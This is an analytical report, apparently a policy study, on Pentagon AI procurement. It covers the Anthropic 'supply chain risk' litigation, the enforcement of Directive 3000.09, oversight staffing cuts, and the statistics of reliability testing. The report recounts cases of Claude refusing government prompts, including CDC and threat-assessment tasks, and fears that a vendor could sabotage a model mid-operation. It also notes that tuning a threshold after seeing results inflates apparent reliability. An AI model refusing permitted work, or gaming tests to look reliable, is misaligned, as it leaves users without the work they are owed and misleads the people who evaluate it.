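Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said DoD had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

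He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, DoD would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He said DoD might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires, to get Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that invoking the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

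Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then published a post that demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He also barred defense contractors from any business with Anthropic, but the government later conceded that this ban had no legal basis.

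The 3 March formal determination rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data. This, he argued, would leave DoD depending on a "black box" in the hands of a hostile party. Michael also said that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. In court, he explained that he was referring to a 4 December meeting where Anthropic suggested that DoD call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits.

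If that account is right, it considerably strengthens the government's case. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile would have no time to call a company. Even for slower decisions, requiring a call would put a private executive between a commander and a lawful order.

That week, DoD's chief information officer told the department's offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Michael was still negotiating, and on 4 March, the day after the determination, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement.

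Little evidence in the record supported the fear of sabotage. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a Claude model once DoD has deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change on its own. Updating it means replacing the whole model with a newer one, which DoD and outside cloud companies test before approving. The usage limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see whether DoD was obeying them.

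### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because DoD had used two statutes. Both allow the government to exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

The statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin blocked the government's actions in March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond. She also held that the statute covers hidden sabotage, not an open refusal to accept contract terms, and added that DoD was free to choose another vendor. By the time of the August ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust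 Anthropic.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under a 2018 procurement law that covers manipulation by "any person". On 8 April, the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how DoD gets AI during an active military conflict.

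Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying at oral argument in May that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and was "still unpredictable". But every large language model is unpredictable to some degree, and DoD kept buying others. Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

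The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that DoD had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in Claude's continued use, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes. The majority decided that training restrictions on certain tasks into Claude counted as manipulating the product. The judges considered what a supplier does to a product's function, not why, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The ruling stands even if Anthropic can't access a model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

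The two courts emphasized different kinds of restriction. Lin focused on a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the Washington majority focused on what the company had trained the model to refuse. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude did decline prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article sympathetic to the Pentagon, says that the appeals record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Such refusals create a compliance problem for a commander, whatever the company's reasons.

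Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to a news report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted (*Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

A calibrated model should report when it doesn't recognize a vehicle instead of labeling it, and developers have to train it to do that. DoD is unlikely to punish caution it has asked for, but the majority's reading gives developers some reason to worry about how DoD will describe caution they add on their own initiative.

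On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling remains in force, but it doesn't stop DoD from excluding Claude from its own contracts under the 2018 law.

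### What other developers accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a leaked memo to staff in which Amodei mentioned a "safety layer" in that deal, presumably software that screens what the model does. Amodei called it "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer.

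The eight AI companies that agreed in May to join the classified networks presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause or expected to. A contract with that clause could still allow a technical safeguard if DoD approved the safeguard and could remove it. The developer would then have some influence over how its model behaves, but no right to forbid a use.

Although their companies accepted, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Several former secretaries of the military services also filed in support of Anthropic, which makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between the military and Silicon Valley.

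### Is a tool that its maker can withdraw unreliable?

The government's best argument is that independence from vendors is itself a kind of reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, Thayer (2026) points to the "operational uncertainty" when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted in MeriTalk, treated the issue as one of authority, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

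A buyer could sensibly prefer a less accurate model if it is always available. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model is correct 95 percent of the time and always available. Another is correct 99 percent of the time but has a one-in-ten chance of becoming unavailable during a campaign because of a dispute with its maker. If a missing answer counts as a failure, the second model succeeds only about 89 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.99). Every unit would also lose it on the same day, and an enemy might choose that day to attack.

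In this example, the more accurate model is the better choice if the chance of withdrawal is below about 4 percent. The chance might well be higher with a vendor that could switch off its model remotely, so NSPM-11's ban on that power makes sense. But Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off. It could refuse to supply the next model, sue over a forbidden use, or train new restrictions into a later version. DoD's tests would probably catch the obvious restrictions before deployment, though perhaps not the subtle ones. Any other AI company could do the same, although a company with declared limits has a more foreseeable reason to. DoD's own order started the removal of Claude from its systems.

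Critics of the Pentagon's position reply that a buyer who wants reliability should want a vendor's warnings about it. If a company told the Army that its fuse often fails below minus 20 degrees, the Army would ask for the test data, run its own trials in the cold and perhaps negotiate a lower price. It would not normally cut the company off, because other suppliers would learn to keep quiet about problems with their own fuses. AI developers could learn the same lesson if companies that admit to weaknesses lose sales to companies that don't. Losing their warnings could be serious, because developers know things about their models that outside testers may take months to discover.

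The government can fairly answer that the fuse company gave a warning but didn't forbid the Army to fire the fuse in the cold. A commander may reasonably decide that a fuse that works 70 percent of the time is better than none, and Anthropic's terms would have taken that kind of decision away from DoD. The reliability argument also supports only one of the two limits well, because the objection to surveillance was mostly about law and civil liberties.

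But DoD could have kept the decision for itself and still used the warning. Anthropic could have handed over its evidence about failures in targeting, and DoD could have tested the claim before deciding. Michael was well placed to order this, since Directive 3000.09 makes his office responsible for overseeing minimum reliability thresholds for autonomous weapons. By Lin's account, the record contained no discussion of DoD's ability to test each Claude model before deployment. Neither "any lawful use" nor NSPM-11's vendor clause requires a seller to disclose known weaknesses, although such a requirement would not reduce DoD's authority.

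Lin's finding of retaliation supports the view that the dispute was about politics and had little to do with procurement, but the Washington majority decided that the exclusion followed from the refused contract term. The demand is easier to establish than the reason for the exclusion. DoD wrote "any lawful use" into its requirements and contracts, could check compliance by seeing whether a company signed, and took business away from the company that refused. That meets this report's definition of paying demand more fully than any reliability requirement in the directive or the memorandum has so far.

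### What this view predicts

If the military mainly buys control, almost every AI contract it signs in 2027 will permit "any lawful use" and bar the vendor from disabling or changing the system without approval. DoD will prefer models it can run on networks under its own authority, and will keep several suppliers ready so it can replace any one of them. Fewer contracts will specify how often a model must be right, and even fewer will require its stated confidence to match its accuracy. The revised directive will keep the operator's ability to stop a weapon and cover the chain of command in more detail, but it need not require stronger evidence of reliability.

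If the military buys control, agencies would end contracts under NSPM-11 because companies restrict lawful uses, and seldom because their models make too many mistakes. Waivers would go to companies whose models are hard to replace. According to Breaking Defense, the memorandum already allows a waiver for Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model in use at the NSA. The NSA is part of DoD, so DoD seems willing to relax even its demand for control when a capability is valuable enough.

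The Anthropic case also helps distinguish this view from the idea that the military always puts speed first. An office that cared only about fielding AI quickly would have kept a model that was already working on its classified networks. DoD instead accepted the trouble of replacing it, although this was easier because rival models were available.

The control view would be weaker if DoD withheld payment from a company because its model was often confidently wrong, even though the company had accepted every term. It would also be weaker if DoD agreed to a vendor's limit on autonomous weapons after tests showed that the model could not do the job. But the view allows DoD to set the same limit on its own authority, by testing the model and deciding not to use it, so a contract's wording would not always show whether DoD wanted control or predictability.

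## Are the rules enforced?

Each of the three views depends on an assumption about whether DoD applies its own rules. DoD can stop applying a rule without repealing it. Officials can formally waive it, place a weapon in an exempt category, buy the weapon by a faster route that avoids the rule or outside compliance checks, or employ too few people to apply the rule.

| How the rule lapses | Who decides | What trace it leaves |
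|---|---|---|
| Formal waiver | For the senior review, the Deputy Secretary | An unclassified notice to the defense committees |
| Exemption | At first, the service that owns the weapon | A note in the program's own files |
| Faster route | The service, when it chooses how to buy | The share of such projects that independent testers oversee |
| Too few people | Nobody in particular, because it follows from decisions on budgets and staff | Empty posts and missed meetings |

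The public evidence is strongest on staffing, which GAO examined in two audits in 2026. Independent testers oversee few fast-route projects, but the evidence doesn't show that those projects skip tests. There is almost no public evidence about waivers and exemptions. The evidence is uneven partly because auditors can count empty posts in personnel records, while a misclassified weapon may not appear in any record.

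### The record of senior reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of Directive 3000.09 took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that DoD had not yet required any weapon to go through the directive's senior review. Since the 2023 reissue, officials have said less. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, spokespeople repeatedly refused in 2023 to discuss whether any particular weapon had been through the review. A senior official said that August that the department had started the process, but that the details were classified. Horowitz, who then ran the policy office responsible, said there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems.

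The only official count that appears to be public is zero, and it is more than seven years old. No waiver appears to be public either.

A count of zero has several possible explanations. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or officials had waived the review for those that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver for urgent military need among the significant loopholes kept from the 2012 version. If no proposed weapon had the triggering features, the services may not have wanted such weapons, or the review may have deterred them from proposing any. A service may also have classified a weapon as semi-autonomous or exempt when senior officials would have disagreed.

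The review quite plausibly deterred some offices. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, described the review under the 2012 directive as "incredibly rigorous". A program manager who could avoid it by having an operator mark each target would be tempted to do so. The rule would still have had an effect, because it would have kept a person choosing the targets. But the program would have bought a video link and a confirm button, and the directive would have given it little reason to buy better recognition software. This outcome fits the control view better than the market view.

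The number of reviews may still be small. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is literally true, few AI weapons now in service would need the review. The same article describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April, that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Such weapons would usually count as autonomous under the directive, so reviews should become more common as the military buys them. If the military fields many of them and the number of reviews stays near zero, exemptions and waivers would be the likely explanation.

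Congress should be able to see whether the rules are enforced before the public can. DoD must send it a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the December 2025 act requires notice of waivers and added legal reviews to what that report must cover. Companies don't get such a report, so a company deciding whether to pay for the evidence a senior review requires can't tell whether DoD holds ten reviews a year or none. This uncertainty weakens any demand the review might create.

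### The operational test office after the cuts

Directive 3000.09 also relies on the operational test office, whose Director belongs to the working group that supports senior reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service. The office has had far fewer people since May 2025.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that no statute required and to cut its staff. According to Military Times (2026), the order reduced the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, abolished all but one of its senior executive posts and ended its contractor support within seven days. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. Staffing had risen to 45 posts by September 2025.

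GAO studied the effects from January to June 2026 and published its audit on 30 June. It compared staffing data from before and after the order, read documents, and interviewed officials in the test office, the Deputy Secretary's office and the agency that supported the layoffs. GAO found that the test office's oversight list stayed between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

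Some programs left the list because they had finished testing or because DoD had cancelled or merged them. The office removed the rest after deciding that it no longer needed to oversee them. Those decisions are hard to judge from outside, because an office that has lost most of its staff has a reason to conclude that a program needs no oversight. In a letter to Hegseth of 12 August 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), members of the two armed services committees asked what part the staff cuts had played in shortening the list, and whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to drop.

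The office's staff shrank faster than its list of programs. Before the order it had about 2.5 programs for each civilian employee (265 programs and 106 employees), and by September 2025 it had about 3.8 (173 programs and 45 employees). These ratios are rough because the staff figures include administrators and leave out military personnel and contractors. The contractors' departure probably made the real change larger.

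The office's action officers, who follow individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. That gap matters for AI weapons because jamming is among the first things an enemy will try against a drone. Hegseth's reorganization also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, which presumably included AI, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. For about two months, staff could not access test data that the Institute for Defense Analyses, an outside research center, managed for them. Deputy directors, who ranked roughly with a two-star general, used to deal with the services. Lower-ranking staff now do that work in addition to their own.

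GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented shortfalls are now more likely to reach troops, but it did not confirm a case in which this had happened. The staffing figures are solid. The evidence about the effects of the cuts comes largely from the remaining staff, who have an obvious reason to object to them but are also best placed to notice what the office now misses. The lack of a confirmed case isn't very reassuring, because it is still early and the office that would normally document such a shortfall has shrunk.

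### Whether the services' own testers fill the gap

Hegseth's order stated that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deliver the best weapons quickly. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, DoD had provided no analysis to justify the reorganization as of May 2026. By then the test office had also missed Congress's deadline for a report on how the reorganization affected its testing.

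If some of the office's functions were redundant, the military services were probably already performing them. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have an operational test organization that plans and runs most tests of that service's weapons. A defender of the cuts can therefore argue that the services' testers will find a faulty fuse or an overconfident recognition model even without Pentagon oversight.

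That is probably right for ordinary faults, since the services' testers know the users and always did most of the work. The argument is weaker when a service badly wants a weapon and the test results are unfavorable, because its testers answer to the service's leaders and don't send Congress an independent report. Congress created the office in 1983 partly for this reason. The letter to Hegseth cites two scandals of the time, over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Army's Sergeant York air-defense gun, which failed its tests.

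The services may also be losing testers of their own. The letter refers to them "reducing their test and evaluation capabilities", but only as the premise of a question and without figures. GAO's December 2025 report on test policy found that the rules for both the major and middle-tier routes largely leave out involving testers early. The letter's signatories wrote in August that DoD and the services had not acted on any of the report's 13 recommendations.

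Outsiders will struggle to check whether the services are filling the gap. By 31 July 2026 DoD had taken all of the test office's past unclassified annual reports off the office's website. Outsiders would have to rely on copies of the old reports and whatever Congress releases to compare the faults testers found before and after the cuts.

### Fast-route projects

In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of middle-tier projects. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, leaving about 95 without an independent overseer. The Director has to add each project individually, which takes time from an already overworked staff, so the staff shortage also leaves more projects on this faster route without oversight. GAO has asked whether Congress should require the office to oversee these projects.

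The action officers' fear that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests is unconfirmed. Confirming it would take evidence that a project moved to the middle tier after a tester objected, or that similar weapons go through weaker tests there than on the ordinary route. Neither kind of evidence is public.

Directive 3000.09 still applies to these projects, but most of them have no one outside the service who would notice poor testing. Kelly's bill would address this for unsupervised weapons by requiring the Director to certify each one before fielding. But an understaffed office would then have to either delay weapons or certify them without close review.

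### Staffing for Responsible AI

GAO's second audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, concerns the Responsible AI tenets. According to the audit, DoD adopted Responsible AI partly to speed up AI adoption. The reasoning in the 2022 implementation plan is that people who trust AI are less hesitant about it and so adopt it sooner.

The Responsible AI Division, under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, is responsible for spreading the tenets. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for it, including one for an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 it had filled three. At that time DoD counted 378 AI projects, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The division doesn't have to supervise them all, because the services and agencies that run the projects are also responsible for applying the tenets. But three people can't offer much help to teams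 that ask for it.

A council meant to help those services and agencies share information also went without meeting from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials from four components said more collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during that period. The council still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets. Of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

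Officials attributed the missed meetings to other work, including guidance on generative AI, and said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. DoD may also have trouble identifying the AI workers it needs. GAO had earlier recommended a timeline for fully defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. DoD planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation, which was still open in May.

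The restructuring may matter as much as the vacancies. Until August 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The post now comes under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. One official is therefore responsible for the staff who promote safeguards, for overseeing autonomous weapons' reliability thresholds and for setting up the Barrier Removal Board. That could make decisions more consistent, but disputes between safeguards and speed may never reach anyone above him.

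The January 2026 strategy also changed the content of the guidance. As GAO reads it, Responsible AI now means using models free from usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications. An office could meet that condition without testing a model.

### What ten projects can show

The ten officials in GAO's survey each answered for one AI project in a different DoD component. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the components as the five military services (including the Space Force), two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and KJZZ report the main answers:

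| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Requirements | Four said that none were aligned with the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | Seven expected it; three didn't know |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had established them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

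The six officials in the first row who had identified risks were doing what the guidance recommends, since the tenets ask teams to look for them. The four who had identified none are more worrying, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked. Monitoring matters because a model's accuracy can fall when an enemy changes its camouflage or engineers retrain the software, and a unit that isn't monitoring will notice the decline only after the model makes mistakes.

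The answers on requirements bear most directly on paying demand, since a written requirement is the first of its four steps. The four answers show that the guidance hadn't visibly shaped the projects' requirements, but a project may still have an ordinary reliability requirement, such as a minimum detection rate, that its official didn't connect with the tenets.

GAO warns that the survey can't be generalized to the whole department. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten projects at random, finding four that lacked requirements aligned with the tenets would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence interval. That result from a random sample would still show that the problem was not rare, because if only one project in twenty lacked such requirements, a random ten would include four or more of them about once in a thousand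 draws.

The sample wasn't random, though, and the direction of any bias is unclear. The department would look better than it is if components reported on their best-run projects, and worse if the projects were unusually new or risky. The answers are also the officials' own accounts. Still, these ten examples show that after four years the requirements for at least some projects didn't reflect the guidance, and that some officials didn't know what would happen to their system once units had it.

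The survey's timing limits what it can add to the argument about speed. GAO updated its descriptions of the projects to March 2026, but the officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, months before Hegseth's AI strategy, so the strategy can't have caused the gaps they described. The tenets were already weak in practice, and the reasons on record are mostly other priorities, vacancies and missing tools rather than a deliberate choice of speed over safety. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems. The Air Force reported that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A contract could solve the Air Force's problem if it required the seller to disclose more.

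None of these officials broke a rule, because the tenets are only guidance. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, told a hearing in May 2025 that the department had enough principles but often lacked clarity about "who is responsible for what".

### A more binding rule in Britain

The British Ministry of Defence has tried to enforce its AI rules by naming officers responsible for compliance. JSP 936, its 2024 policy on dependable AI, contains directives for the whole ministry. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes how 17 bodies, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each officer must submit an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, that their body complies with the ministry's AI policies.

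The American components also chose people to lead on Responsible AI, and CDAO officials told GAO that this was one of the first parts of the 2022 plan to be completed. The main difference is that the British officers must report each year on what their organizations have done.

The results so far are modest, and the ministry describes its implementation as "at a formative stage". Over half of the bodies had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics by October 2025, and a minority reported that they weren't yet using AI. The British policy has not solved the staffing problem either. Some of the senior officers depend on technical experts who help alongside their main jobs, and in their statements they asked for dedicated teams, particularly in the larger organizations.

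The ministry says JSP 936 has made it easier for companies to work with the ministry because they can understand its requirements. This fits the market view, but the ministry is assessing its own policy and gives no example of a contract that changed as a result. The senior officers don't test or certify AI systems, and local managers handle most of the risks. A body could therefore submit a well-documented statement about its procedures and still field a model that is often wrong.

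Britain's yearly statement makes neglect harder to hide. The Pentagon's council stopped meeting in late 2024, but GAO didn't report this until October 2026, more than a year after the meetings had resumed. A British body that let its work lapse would have to admit it in its next statement, fail to submit one, or mislead the ministry in a document that auditors can check. DoD has agreed to give its council a charter and could use it to ask each component for a similar yearly statement. Adding that request would take little effort, but the division's three employees would have to read the statements.

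## Can testing show that an AI system is reliable?

Enforcing a test rule achieves little if the test can't distinguish a reliable system from an unreliable one. A company would gain nothing by building the better system, because a worse competitor's product would get the same result. Testers can calculate the minimum evidence they need with a formula commonly used for mechanical and electrical equipment. AI systems usually require more evidence, because combat conditions differ from those on a test range, engineers keep changing the software, and some systems answer the same question differently each time.

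### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the Army wants to show that its vehicle-recognition drone is right at least 90 percent of the time. Testers show it n vehicles and pass it only if it makes no mistakes. Let R be the reliability they want to show, here 0.9. If the trials are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a drone with a reliability of exactly R passes with probability Rⁿ. A drone that falls short of R has a smaller chance of passing.

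The testers decide how much luck to allow. If they want confidence C, they set the chance of a lucky pass at 1 − C:

Rⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

A drone must complete 22 trials without a failure to demonstrate 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence (ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 = −2.303 / −0.105 ≈ 21.9, rounded up). Here, "90 percent confidence" means that a drone less than 90 percent reliable would pass the test no more than one time in ten.

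Testers may also allow one failure. The drone then has a second way to pass, because the single mistake could fall in any of the n trials, and this adds n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ to the chance of a lucky pass. Keeping the total at 10 percent takes about 70 percent more trials:

| Reliability to show, at 90% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 38 |
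| 99% | 230 | 388 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 3,889 |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about ten times as many tests. A military service can run 230 tests by flying a cheap drone past vehicles, but it can't fire 2,302 missiles.

The testers must choose the rule before they start. Suppose they plan 22 trials, see one failure, and then decide to continue to 38. A drone that is right exactly 90 percent of the time now has two chances to pass, and will pass about 14 percent of the time instead of 10. Adjusting the product to suit the test causes a similar problem. Recognition software has a threshold for how strong a match must be before it reports a vehicle, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing this threshold after seeing the results can make a system look more reliable than it is.

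A drone that meets the Army's requirement can also fail the test by chance. A drone that is right 95 percent of the time exceeds a 90 percent requirement, but it has only a 32 percent chance of getting through 22 trials without a mistake. Allowing one failure in 38 trials raises that to 43 percent. A drone would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable to pass the 22-trial test nine times out of ten. A test that reliably passed the 95 percent drone and failed a 90 percent one would need roughly 180 trials. If the Army pays for only 22, it will often turn away companies that meet its requirement, which weakens their reason to invest in meeting it.

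The formula can also be solved for reliability. If a system succeeds in all n trials, the reliability shown is (1 − C)^(1/n). *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this to language models that turned written descriptions into formal engineering models. On the first attempt, 309 of 604 cases passed an automatic check of the output's form. When software sent the errors back for correction, all 604 eventually passed, which shows about 99.5 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. This figure applies only to the four models and the kinds of prompts tested, and it measures only whether the output passed the check. Nearly half of the cases passed only after checking and retrying, which there is time for when an office drafts a plan but not when a munition is in its final dive.

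### Trials that don't resemble combat

The formula holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the system will face. Suppose the drone is right 99.9 percent of the time in clear weather and 80 percent of the time in smoke. If testers fly all 230 trials in clear weather, the drone has a 79 percent chance of passing and being certified as 99 percent reliable. But in a battle where half the vehicles are behind smoke, it will be right only about 90 percent of the time.

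A remedy is to write down how often each condition should occur and draw test cases at random from that description. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for the number of cases needed. If a buyer allows a failure rate of 1 percent and testers expect the true rate to be about half that, they need roughly 770 random cases for 95 percent confidence. The paper also notes that labeling that many cases usually takes a long time, and that the cases an office already has often don't match the description.

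The remedy works better for weather than for an enemy, because an enemy will use a decoy more often if it works. A failure rate measured against last year's tactics may therefore be wrong as soon as the fighting starts. Testers can ask a red team to find the conditions in which the drone does worst, and they would learn more from this than from another hundred ordinary flights. But the red team's trials are no longer a random sample, so testers can't use the formula to calculate a reliability figure from them. A sensible test report would give both the failure rate measured in stated conditions and the worst failures the red team found.

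### When the same question gets different answers

A conventional fire-control program normally gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may not, because the software that runs it usually picks each word partly at random from several likely ones. The variation is greater in an AI agent, in which a model takes a series of steps and uses tools, because each step affects the next.

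*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 language models three times on each of 73 tasks that involved following aircraft emergency procedures. In 268 of the 876 combinations of model and task (30.6 percent), the model passed some runs and failed others. A buyer who looked only at average success rates would miss differences in consistency. Two models averaged 58.9 and 59.4 percent, but the first succeeded in all three runs on 50.7 percent of the tasks and the second on only 42.5 percent.

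The models mostly failed by omitting steps they were able to perform. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half the steps missing from a failed run appeared in another run of the same task. A single successful demonstration therefore shows that a model can follow the procedure but gives little assurance that it will do so in an emergency.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap when it ran each of 87 tasks five times with Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. The agent passed 19.3 percent of the individual runs, but it passed only 12 tasks (13.8 percent) all five times. It passed another 12 tasks in some runs but not all. Running each task once would not have shown which successes were repeatable.

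But repeating a task adds less evidence than trying a new one. In that experiment, 78 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between tasks and the rest from differences between runs. Suppose testers give an agent ten targeting problems and run each one 23 times, for 230 runs. If the agent varied in the same way, those runs would be equivalent to only about 13 independent trials after a standard correction for repeated measurements. Even with no failures, they would show a reliability of about 83 percent, compared with 99 percent for 230 different problems.

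Testers therefore need many different problems to learn how often the agent succeeds, and repeated runs to learn which successes they can count on. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates these two measurements by sorting results into scenarios, tasks within a scenario, and repeated attempts at a task. It also cites research that found reliability doesn't necessarily improve as much as capability, so testers can't assume that a newer, more capable model needs fewer repeated runs.

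*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing each time, as well as whether it succeeds consistently. An agent that reaches the right answer through different steps each time is harder to audit, and Directive 3000.09 requires that the people who work with a weapon be able to audit its technology.

### An update every two weeks

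Suppose the enemy keeps changing its camouflage, so the company retrains the drone's recognition model every two weeks. Testers spend five working days on each version, and units use it once it passes. To show 99 percent reliability, the testers need 230 trials without a failure in those five days, or 46 a day. If the range can run only ten a day, each version gets 50 trials, which can show about 95.5 percent reliability at best. Running 230 trials on each of the year's 26 versions would take 5,980 trials. At an invented cost of $2,000 each, that is almost $12 million from the program's own budget.

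This calculation treats every version as a completely new product, which is too strict. If an update only changes the color of the operator's display, the old trials are still good evidence about recognition. Say that a share w of the evidence carries over from one version to the next. After many updates, n new trials per version are worth n + wn + w²n and so on, which adds up to n/(1 − w). If half the evidence carries over, 115 trials per version are enough to keep up the equivalent of 230. If 80 percent carries over, 46 are enough, and the range can fly those in a week. (This assumes that the earlier versions didn't fail either.)

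Choosing w is the hard part because the formula doesn't supply it. Retraining can correct the model's errors on netted trucks and create new ones on ambulances. Testers can look for new errors with a regression test, which runs the new version on stored images that the old version got right. They could check thousands of images overnight. But this test can't measure how well the new version copes with an enemy that reacts to it.

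Reliability engineers have long tracked how a product's failures decline as they fix its faults, a method called reliability growth. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts this method, accelerated testing and field monitoring to AI, and concludes that the old principles are still usable but that AI urgently needs new measurements. Reliability growth is easiest to trust when a repair doesn't affect the rest of the product, as when engineers strengthen a hinge, but retraining an AI system may change any of its answers.

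For language models, w may be close to zero, because a vendor's new release can differ from the old one throughout. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new releases leaves about 21 working days. Software can run thousands of questions in that time, but writing realistic military questions and deciding what the right answers are is much slower work.

### What the Pentagon's test documents ask for

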